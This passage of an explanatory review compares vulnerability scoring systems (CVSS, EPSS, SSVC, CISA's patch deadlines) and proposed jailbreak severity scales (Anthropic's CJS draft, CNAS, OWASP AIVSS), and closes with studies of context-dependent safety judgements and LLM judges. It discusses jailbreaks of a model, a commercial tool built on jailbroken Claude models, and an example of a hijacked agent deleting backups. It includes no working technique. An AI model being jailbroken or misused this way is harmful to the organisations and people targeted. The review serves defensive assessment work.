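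The systems hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, every pair of systems scored between −0.01 and 0.03. This is partly because the researchers measured agreement by cutting the CVSS and EPSS scales into ten equal bands, so a flaw with an EPSS score of 0.15 would "agree" only with a CVSS score between 1 and 2. EPSS scores are mostly tiny, unlike CVSS scores, so the two would disagree on this test even if they ranked the flaws identically. When the researchers compared only the rankings, they found a weak to moderate correlation between CVSS and EPSS.

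The top of the list matters more for patching, and agreement there was poor. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems, even though ties expanded the CVSS list to 198 flaws and the SSVC list for high-mission organisations to 279. Four random lists of roughly those sizes would share about three flaws, so five is not much better than chance.

Disagreement between the systems doesn't show that any of them is wrong, because CVSS rates damage and ease of attack, while EPSS forecasts attempted attacks. Koscinski and colleagues then compared the scores with real attacks, which is more informative.

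Of the 600 flaws, 13 were in the KEV catalogue. CVSS scored 12 of these at 7.0 or higher. EPSS scored nine below 0.1 and only one high, and had no score for the other three. The researchers conclude that EPSS underperforms as a predictor and that CVSS more consistently gave exploited flaws high scores.

The praise for CVSS is too generous, because CVSS also gave 7.0 or more to over half of the 600 flaws. A system that rated everything 10 would have caught all 13. EPSS put only two flaws above 0.7, and one of them was in the catalogue. With numbers this small, neither result is strong evidence of which system ranks flaws better.

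The SSVC results for the same 13 flaws, all of which attackers were known to have used, show how much the deployment can matter. Five of the flaws were rated Track, the least urgent label ("normal schedule"), for an organisation with a low mission rating, but all 13 were rated Act ("immediately") for one with a high rating.

Koscinski and colleagues then checked EPSS against all 1,226 flaws in the catalogue. They used its scores from the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024 and excluded any from after CISA listed the flaw. Before listing, only 19.9% of the flaws had ever scored 0.5 or higher, 8.3% had scored 0.9 or higher, and 22.4% had no score.

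A good forecast of a rare event is usually low, so this does not mean that EPSS failed 80% of the time. Suppose a perfectly calibrated EPSS gives 20 flaws a score of 0.6 and another 980 a score of 0.03. Attackers will try to exploit about 12 of the first group and 29 of the second, so only 29% of the attacked flaws will have scored above 0.5. In the real data, the figure is 26% when flaws without a score are left out.

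A cutoff of 0.5 is also far higher than necessary, since the EPSS rule that matched CVSS on coverage in 2022 used 0.088. A fairer test would rank all flaws by each system, take equal numbers from the top of each list and count how many later entered the KEV catalogue. Neither Koscinski and colleagues nor Jacobs and colleagues ran this test.

A gap remains between the two studies' results, probably because they counted different things. The sensors recorded attempts against almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, about two-thirds of the number they recorded over the full six and a half years. Attackers evidently keep returning to the same flaws, so much of EPSS's success in the 2022 test may come from recognising flaws already under attack. Koscinski and colleagues tested whether EPSS flags flaws before CISA knows of any attacks on them, which is harder.

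EPSS therefore seems useful for sorting a large backlog of old flaws but poor at giving early warning of new ones. It can't help with a flaw that attackers use before anyone has published it. The monthly snapshots could have missed scores that jumped a few days before a listing. They also end before versions 4 and 5, so the newer models may do better.

### Scores on a reconstructed power grid

Industrial equipment is a harder case than Microsoft's products, which are in offices everywhere and which attackers can make money from. Hellsten and colleagues applied four scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in December 2015, cutting off up to 225,000 customers for about three hours. The real layout is not public, so they built a simplified version with 12 systems and 27 software products, which gave them 659 records of flaws.

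SSVC put 621 of these (94%) in Track and only two in Act. It was the only one of the four systems that used each machine's place in the network, so the most contextual rating produced the least detailed list. This happened because most of the flaws showed no sign of real attacks, and SSVC's decision tree gives such signs a lot of weight. We can't tell whether SSVC's ratings were right, because the study has no record of which flaws attackers later used.

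The other comparison was with IronMiner, a threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin. IronMiner correlated strongly with EPSS (0.77, where 1 means the two scores rank flaws identically), and both correlated only moderately with CVSS. This is expected because Lockheed Martin trained IronMiner to predict which flaws are in the KEV catalogue. Three of the study's authors work for the company, though the paper doesn't claim that IronMiner performed best.

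EPSS gave most of the grid's flaws very low scores, with a median of 0.04. Hellsten and colleagues suggest that criminals have little interest in substations because attacks on them are hard to turn into money, though the attackers in 2015 weren't after money. The scores may also be low because there were no sensors in place to detect attacks on substations. The score alone can't separate these explanations, so a grid operator can't conclude from a 0.04 that a flaw is safe.

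The researchers also thought 30 days was too short for this kind of equipment, so they converted the scores to a full year by assuming that the monthly chance stays constant. Their formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), turns 4% a month into 39% a year. They call the assumption naive, and it probably inflates the results a lot. If attackers tried a random 4% of flaws each month, independently of earlier months, they would try about 40% of all flaws within a year, but the sensors saw attempts against only 6.4% in six and a half years. An operator who patches once a year does need a longer forecast, but that would require a model trained to make one.

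### The US government's new patch deadlines

The US government has written a simplified form of SSVC into its rules. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, sets how quickly civilian federal agencies must fix each flaw on each machine. It replaces the 2021 directive behind the KEV catalogue, but the catalogue continues.

Four yes-or-no facts determine the deadline: whether untrusted people can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, on the website of the SSVC project, lists the result for all 16 combinations:

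| Flaw | Not exposed, not in KEV | Exposed, not in KEV | Not exposed, in KEV | Exposed, in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic check |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days + forensic check |

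"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. The forensic check looks for signs that attackers have already broken in.

The directive doesn't use the CVSS score as an input. Its closest input is the degree of control, which it compares to severity in CVSS, but this affects the required action least often. Changing one input while holding the other three constant gives eight comparisons for each input. A KEV listing changes the required action in all eight, exposure and automation in six each, and the degree of control in five. For a flaw that is neither exposed nor in the KEV catalogue, total control gets the same deadline as partial control.

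The flaw that scored 9.8 in the CVSS example gives attackers total control. Suppose they can automate the attack, the flaw isn't in the KEV catalogue, and an agency has it on both a public web server and an internal machine. The agency needs to fix the web server within 3 days and the internal machine within 60, although the base score is 9.8 on both.

Now suppose CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue on day 10. The internal machine's deadline drops from 60 days to 3, and the agency has to check it for intruders. If the web server still has the flaw, taking it off the internet no longer extends its deadline, which is 3 days with or without exposure. Before the listing, doing so would have extended the deadline from 3 days to 60.

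The directive is a little unclear about when those 3 days begin. According to the text reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, they begin when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it, whichever comes first. Taken literally, this rule would make the internal machine a week overdue as soon as CISA listed the flaw. CISA presumably didn't intend this. Under its guidance, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the hours for the forensic check start at the listing.

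The directive sensibly has CISA publish the three facts about each flaw, while each agency determines only whether its own machines are exposed, which scanners can mostly detect. If several methods disagree, the agency has to assume the machine is exposed. This takes much less work than filling in a full set of CVSS environmental metrics for every flaw.

But CISA hasn't finished its share. According to the security company VulnCheck, only 45.8% of CVEs have the SSVC data that the table needs, and agencies have to assess the rest themselves. Without that data, the deadline for an exposed machine with a flaw outside the KEV catalogue could be anything from 3 to 60 days, depending on whether the attack can be automated and how much control it gives the attacker.

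The directive also drops SSVC's question about mission and well-being, so a public page about visitor parking and a public portal for disability benefits get the same deadline for the same flaw. Leaving the question out loses information, because it moved five of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws from the bottom label to the top one. But it is also the question that depends most on judgement, and an agency could choose its answer to get more time, whereas exposure is easier for outsiders to check.

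In return, agencies can postpone a lot of work. CISA told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that over 60% of flaws could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive's release, to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet. CISA must reassess the deadlines against data every year.

Even with complete data, the table will underrate some flaws, because it rates each one separately and attackers often combine them. *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, by Securin, which sells its own risk rankings, gives the example of a flaw in an exposed IBM web server and another in the Windows login system deep inside the network. Neither is in the KEV catalogue, and an agency could defer both. But an attacker could use them together to get from the internet to control of the whole network. An agency could catch this only by mapping which machines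 lead to which others, and a yes-or-no entry for public exposure doesn't record those connections.

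## How are jailbreaks and agent flaws scored?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The AI industry has no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when a leading model went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about one jailbreak.

### The Fable 5 dispute

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the US government's response to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 as a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is very capable at hacking. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the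 model, even those living in the United States. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

The controls began on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The controls lasted until 30 June, when Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was coming back with a better classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests and outputs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) confirmed that the new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

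Anthropic called the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration stressed that the report came from a credible partner. The partner's credibility is a reason to believe that the jailbreak existed, but not that it was severe. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic's own tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations.

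This is good evidence that the demonstrations gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because researchers usually demonstrate a technique on only a few tasks. The technique might also have worked on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. To find out, somebody would have to try it on tasks the weaker models fail.

Testers find jailbreaks too often for governments to treat every one as an emergency, so governments can't avoid these questions. In April, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. In June, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

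### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a scale for rating jailbreaks. Quartz reports that it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a first draft was published on 3 July.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (None, or "Informational") to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

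- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on? A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
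- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? One that is already public gets full marks.

Only the first two describe how bad the harm could be. The others mostly affect how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen, so a CJS level is closer to a risk rating than its name suggests.

The assessor adds the four scores and looks up the level for the total. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, so adding scores is like multiplying the quantities they represent. This fits the definition of expected harm as likelihood multiplied by severity. If each point stood for a tripling of risk, for example, two extra points would make a jailbreak nine times as serious.

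A sum of logarithms can't represent a true zero, though. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should get the lowest rating even if it is famous and easy to use, but a simple sum would still add points for both. Anthropic therefore adds a rule that if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The sum can still treat very different jailbreaks alike. A technique that scores 1 on every axis totals 4. So does a secret technique that gives experts dangerous help but works on a single flaw and takes great skill to use (4 for capability gain and 0 for the rest). The second seems much more worrying if a capable government's hackers find it.

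Assessors can correct for this by raising the computed level, which the draft allows. Anthropic suggests doing so when, for example, a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or it becomes worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. Assessors may never set the level below the computed one. This stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing level, but the developer could still give low scores on the axes in the first place.

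### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw. In two versions, the jailbreak happens in December 2021 and no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak gets a higher rating in these versions because it provides a real capability gain.

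In the third version, somebody does the same thing today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak falls to CJS-0. Anthropic points out that the model behaved in essentially the same way each time and that the level changed "because the baseline moved".

The example fits the output better than the model. A model that could find Log4Shell in 2021 without being told about it could probably find other unknown flaws too, and that ability would remain dangerous after Log4Shell became public. A model that finds Log4Shell today may just remember reading about it. An assessor rescoring the 2021 jailbreak should therefore test it on flaws that are still unknown, rather than set the gain to 0 because its most famous result is out of date.

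Anthropic doesn't explain how such a rescoring would work, and its rule against lowering a level could be read in two ways. The rule might apply only within one assessment, so a later assessor could start afresh and reach a lower level. The Log4Shell example supports this reading, since Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment. But the example compares imaginary assessments at different dates, not an old assessment with its revision. The rule might also cover later assessments, in which case a jailbreak rated Critical in 2021 would stay Critical even after it became harmless, and such jailbreaks would gradually accumulate on the Critical list.

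The first reading is more sensible, but it can hide a growing risk because the baseline changes. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a developer can rescore its own serious jailbreak at 0 without having fixed anything. Keeping the original level and its date next to the new one would at least show why the level changed.

Anthropic uses the same moving baseline to decide what Fable 5 may do. It wants the model's filters to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it treats searches those models can do as low-risk. A request could change category if a rival released a better model.

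Discoverability can push a rating the other way. A technique can score 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but would get the maximum score if it leaked. Selling access to a jailbroken model can have a similar effect without a leak. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of a tool like this don't need to find or understand a jailbreak. Scoring a confidential technique 0 also seems too lenient, because someone else could find it independently.

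### What can the jailbroken system reach?

None of the four axes covers the system in which the model runs. Resilient Cyber objects that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is a completely different event from jailbreaking a model that can act by itself on a company's production systems, even if the technique is the same. It expects that organisations will have to account for this difference themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

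Whether the omission matters depends on whose system the attacker is using. Some attackers jailbreak a model through their own account and use it to attack someone else. They choose the target and supply most of the access, so it makes sense to ask what the model adds to their existing tools. This situation worried the US government in June, and the CJS scale fits it fairly well.

An attacker can also take over an agent that belongs to somebody else. Suppose a company's agent has administrator access to its servers, and a jailbreak gets the agent to delete the backups. Beginners already know how to delete files, so the jailbreak adds no expertise and would score 0 on the CJS scale, even though it gave the attacker access to the company's servers. A baseline of widely available tools misses this gain, because no rival model or public scanner has that company's passwords.

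Security specialists seem to be paying more attention to what agents may do. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP moved "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than it needs, from sixth place to third in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications.

### How AIVSS scores an agent

OWASP also has a scoring system that does include the agent's powers, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. AppSec Adventures, in *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), expected version 1.0 during 2026, but 0.8 still appears to be the latest.

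AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score and adds points for the agent. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, then applies two formulas from OWASP:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the difference between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the agent's powers add part of that difference to the score. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if there is no known attack. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. By default, assessors use 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

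Two invented systems, a help-desk chatbot and a payments agent, share a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. The factor scores below follow OWASP's rubric.

| Factor | Help-desk chatbot | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
| Takes instructions in ordinary language | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uses information about its surroundings | 0 | 0.5 |
| Responds differently to identical inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
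| Makes decisions that are hard to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remembers earlier work | 0.5 | 1 |
| Switches between identities or permissions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Works with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Changes its own code or settings | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.0** | **6.0** |

With the default values, the chatbot's uplift is 4 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.776, for a final score of 6.8 (Medium). The payments agent's uplift is 4 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.328, for a final score of 8.3 (High). The order is right, and the factor scores also help in choosing a fix. If most of a score comes from the agent, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, since patching the flaw won't help much.

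### Problems with the AIVSS formula

AIVSS gives all ten factors equal weight, although some matter much more than others. A payment system might act alone and have powerful tools, but take only structured commands, keep full logs and have no memory. It would score 1 on two factors and 0 on the rest, for a total of 2.0. The help-desk chatbot also has a total of 2.0, so AIVSS would give both the same score for any flaw with the same CVSS score, even though only the payment system can move money.

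The base score might differ in practice, because OWASP tells assessors to rate damage to other systems according to everything the agent can reach. But the agent's tools then count twice, once in the base score and once as a factor. OWASP doesn't apply this instruction consistently in its examples. In one, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply, yet the CVSS assessment records no damage to other systems.

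AIVSS is also better at raising flaws' scores than at ranking them. For any one agent with fixed factor scores, the AIVSS score is a linear function of the CVSS score. The payments agent's score, for example, is 5.82 + 0.418 × the CVSS score. Its flaws therefore stay in the same order as under CVSS, but their scores are compressed into a range from about 5.8 to 10. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 1.0 gets a 6.2.

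OWASP says that AIVSS can significantly reshuffle the order of flaws, which is possible if they are in different agents or if the assessor scores the factors separately for each flaw. But in OWASP's ten worked examples, only one pair changes places: a failure that spreads between agents moves above an impersonation attack. The main effect is that almost everything becomes urgent. CVSS rates three of the ten Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP also tells users to ignore differences within a band, so a team with those seven Critical flaws would have no basis for choosing between them. (OWASP chose these examples to illustrate its main security risks, so an ordinary sample might be more varied.)

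The lowest score among the examples is the hardest to justify. In that example, an attacker gradually changes the goals of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The assistant has no tools relevant to the attack, and the CVSS score is 2.1, but the final score is 7.1, which is High. Microsoft's severity table gives no severity rating to an attack that can only influence a model's output. Microsoft's approach may miss some harm from bad advice, but a High rating for this example seems excessive.

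The mitigation factor has the opposite problem. Strong protections multiply the score by 0.67, so no flaw in a strongly protected agent can score above 6.7, which is Medium. The payments agent's 8.3 falls to 5.6, below both the chatbot's 6.8 and the original CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. OWASP does require evidence that the protections work, and it says 0.67 is provisional and will be adjusted as data come in. For now, though, a company can lower any Critical flaw to Medium by persuading an assessor to rate its protections "strong".

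Evidence of real attacks changes the score much less. If attackers start using a flaw that already had public attack code, the payments agent's score rises only from 8.3 to 8.4. OWASP argues that the gap between a demonstration and an attack is negligible for agents, because many exploits are just text and AI can turn a description into a working attack. It's plausible that attacks are this easy, but evidence of them could still help people decide what to fix first, and CISA's deadlines for ordinary software depend heavily on that evidence.

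### What each scheme holds fixed

CNAS proposes a third way to assess jailbreaks, using four axes. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and unlike CJS, it covers subjects beyond cybersecurity. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, with a low rating for capabilities that are already available. Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. CNAS gives no numbers and no formula for combining the axes.

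| | CJS | CNAS's proposal | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A way past a model's cyber safeguards | A jailbreak in any domain | A security flaw in an agent |
| Attackers' existing tools | Can reduce the rating to 0 | Count under "unlocks" | Not included |
| Powers of the deployed system | Not included | Partly, under depth | Ten factors |
| Spread or use of the attack | Discoverability | Diffusion | Threat multiplier |
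| Protections | Only if a jailbreak is slow to fix | Not a separate axis | Mitigation factor |

A CJS level can change when a rival releases a new model, but it is the same for every product built on the rated model. AIVSS scores are nearly the opposite. They change when a company gives its agent a new tool, but not when a rival releases a model. OWASP's list of triggers for a new assessment includes new tools, models and integrations, changes in the threat, and regular reviews. The CJS draft has no such list, though it probably needs one more than AIVSS does, because the events that change its ratings happen outside the developer's own systems.

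A company with an agent could use both AIVSS and CJS, but it couldn't use a CJS level as an input to AIVSS. AIVSS starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score, and a CJS level of 3 has no equivalent on that scale. OWASP is also developing a decision-tree method based on SSVC, which could include a jailbreak's severity as one of several questions without converting it to a decimal score.

### Who should score a jailbreak?

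Anthropic was a party to the dispute that led to its scale, and the scale favours its side. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything the Fable 5 jailbreak allowed, the capability gain was 0 or close to it. A score of 0 would have made the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of how many people knew about it. Amazon, whose researchers reportedly found the jailbreak, is also helping to write the scale. That may provide some balance, but both companies sell access to AI models.

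The idea behind the rule is still reasonable. CNAS, which was not a party to the dispute, also gives low ratings to capabilities that attackers already have, but unlike Anthropic's rule, it doesn't end the assessment on that basis alone. The result under Anthropic's rule depends heavily on which tools count as available and who tests them, and a developer has an interest in both.

Outside researchers already complain about this kind of control. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that even FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, sees developers dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and give no guarantee that they will act. Researchers can now submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through an Anthropic programme, but Anthropic reviews the submissions.

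Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing standards group to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP's AIVSS project as the best fit. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, meanwhile proposed its own CVSS-style system in November, which grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria look very similar to three of the four in Anthropic's draft.

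CNAS wants the government to do the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and variants of it, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. The government would match its response to the rating, ranging from asking for a patch to restricting access to verified users or shutting off public access. In June, by contrast, the government imposed export controls while the severity was still in dispute.

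Testing across the industry is the most useful part of this proposal, because it would produce evidence on the question that divided Anthropic and the government. The developer would also no longer choose the comparison models. But the government isn't neutral either, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5, and its staff might find it awkward to report that their department had overreacted. Assessors could publish the names of the models that reproduced a behaviour, with the test dates and success rates, without revealing how the jailbreak works. This would make either side's rating easier to challenge.

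## Do people rate the same AI output differently when they know the context?

AIVSS scores and CISA's patch deadlines change with the deployment because their designers chose to make them do so. Researchers can test whether people's own judgements change in the same way by keeping a request or an answer the same and varying only what the raters know.

### The same request in two contexts

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on people. It pairs chatbot requests that look harmful with descriptions of their context, such as who is asking and in what setting. To take an invented example, a question about picking locks could come from a student on a locksmiths' course or from somebody outside a neighbour's house. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the data cover 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and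 about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations.

Context changed people's judgements, with a p-value below 0.0001. We can infer little from that p-value about the size of the effect, because the experiment collected almost 19,000 judgements. If those judgements were independent, a difference of about three percentage points between safe and unsafe contexts would be enough to produce a p-value that low.

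The results by category suggest that context had a fairly broad effect. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reused the data and dropped only four of the 45 categories, in which context made too little difference. People considered every request about child-related crimes unsafe in both contexts. In the other three categories (evading law enforcement, non-sexual explicit content and promoting social stereotypes), judgements didn't shift significantly. A fixed label would lose little accuracy for child-related crimes, but it would be wrong for many requests in most other categories.

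The experiment probably exaggerates how much context matters in ordinary use, because the researchers chose contexts that would push ratings in opposite directions. Two real deployments of a chatbot usually differ less. People also chose only between "safe" and "unsafe", so the results can't show whether context would move a severity grade from High to Medium.

People can agree about context when somebody spells it out. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), two people checked 88 scenarios, each with an added fact that was supposed to change the best answer. They agreed on whether it did in 84 of the scenarios. But they could see the answer the researchers had in mind, which must have made agreeing easier.

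### The same advice for different users

For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked three chatbots 48 questions about money and health. They had each answer rated for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with and without a profile of the user. People who said they had professional experience in finance or healthcare wrote the profiles, which described users with low, medium or high vulnerability. The study was later presented as *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026).

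The raters in this study were not people. OpenAI's o3 model did all the rating, as an "LLM judge", a language model that scores other models' answers. Averaged over the three chatbots, its scores were:

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health advice | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The score for identical advice fell by about two points when the judge learned that the user was highly vulnerable. In one case, a chatbot suggested a calorie deficit and weigh-ins once or twice a week, and mentioned disordered eating only at the end. This is ordinary diet advice, but the user in the profile was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia.

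However, some of the drop comes from the instructions. Kempermann and colleagues told the judge it could score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with strong resources. If the judge always did so, the instructions would account for about half of the drop for highly vulnerable users and all of the rise for the least vulnerable ones.

The judge may also have been too strict about some profiles. In another case, a chatbot suggested putting an inheritance in a savings account while deciding what to do with it. The user had $3,500 of high-interest credit card debt, and Kempermann and colleagues object that he would lose money by saving instead of repaying. But the same answer told him to pay off any debt with an interest rate above about 7–8%. A rating of 2 or 3 seems harsh, and the study has no expert ratings to check it against.

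In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question. With five facts, the gap between ratings with and without the full profile fell to 0.7–0.9 points for highly vulnerable users asking about money, and to 1.3–1.4 points for those asking about health. Some of the gap closed because the judge without a profile could read the added facts too, so the drop doesn't show that the chatbots' advice improved by that much.

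CASE-Bench is therefore good evidence that context changes people's judgements of requests. *Safe for Whom?* shows only that context changes a model's ratings of answers. Neither study had people grade the severity of the same output in different deployments, as security teams do.

### How benchmarks handle context

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, build context into a benchmark by weighting each test by the harm that a biased answer could do. HALF uses 12 datasets to test how fairly models treat different groups of people. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health are "severe" and get a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation are "moderate" (2), while news summaries and general chatbots are "mild" (1). The overall score is the weighted average:

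HALF score = 100 × Σ(weight × fairness score) ÷ Σ(weight)

The weights are based on how each kind of system is typically used. Mekky and colleagues accept that some uses need a different tier, such as medical translation, which they would treat as severe.

Raising translation's weight from 2 to 3 would hardly affect the overall score. The six severe, three moderate and three mild datasets have a combined weight of 27, so translation's share would rise from 7% to 11%. Recalculating the scores from the published results moves no model by a full point and leaves the ranking unchanged.

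Even the original weights matter less than Mekky and colleagues suggest. GPT-4.1 ranks fifth with or without them, though the paper reports that it came second without weights and fourth with them. The paper's table gives GPT-4.1 an unweighted average of 60.3, but the average of its 12 scores is 48.6. Across all eight models, the weights only reverse the order within two pairs of adjacent models with similar scores.

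The separate results for each domain are more useful. A hospital choosing a translation system could see that o4-mini scored 0.81 on translation and Claude 4 scored 0.70, although Claude 4 has the higher overall score. (The test covers gender bias in translation, so the hospital would still need to check for medical errors.)

MLCommons, an industry consortium, adapts its results less to each use. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that gives a system an overall grade, from Poor to Excellent, for how well it resists prompts in 12 hazard categories. This makes systems easy to compare and avoids the need to defend a set of weights. But a homework helper and a crisis line that use the same model would start with the same grade, even though a bad answer about self-harm is much more likely to reach someone at risk on the crisis line.

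### Do automated judges agree with people?

Contextual ratings would be much cheaper if models could do them well. On yes-or-no questions, models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the model judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels, while pairs of humans agreed on 88.9%.

*BARC-Bench* (2026) reports similar figures for a judge that decides whether an agent did anything unsafe, given its permissions and the likely consequences. The judge matched the majority of three reviewers in 90% of 300 cases, and the reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time. But the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which probably raised both rates.

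Judges do worse when they have to rate how harmful an answer is. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 answers for harm without seeing the judge's scores. The experts agreed closely (0.853, where 1 is perfect). The judge ranked the answers in a moderately similar order (a correlation of 0.627), but its scores were 18.4 points higher, apparently on a 100-point scale. The gap was smallest for the most harmful answers, so the judge mainly overrated the milder ones. A team could still use such scores for a rough ranking, but any cutoff based on the experts' scale would put too many answers in the top tier.

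High agreement can also be misleading when most cases have the same answer. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge's severity scores for counselling dialogues with the verdicts of two experts. The judge and the experts agreed on 78–87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33–0.39. The experts only marked whether each dialogue was harmful, so the comparison can't show whether a dialogue the judge scored 4 out of 5 deserved a 4.

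Two judges can also disagree about how harmful an answer is. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two models agreed 95% of the time on whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request, but gave its answer the same harm score only 63% of the time. Almost all the other scores were one point apart, which is a small difference unless it puts the answer in a different severity tier.

Agreement also depends on the kind of harm and what the judges have to decide. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found kappas of about 0.9 for several judges on whether a model refused a request about violence or extremism. For "operational misuse", agreement was low on most criteria. A study of replies to users with psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), found kappas from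 0.34 to 0.97 across its criteria. A majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74, slightly below the best single judge's 0.75.

### Do judges agree with themselves?

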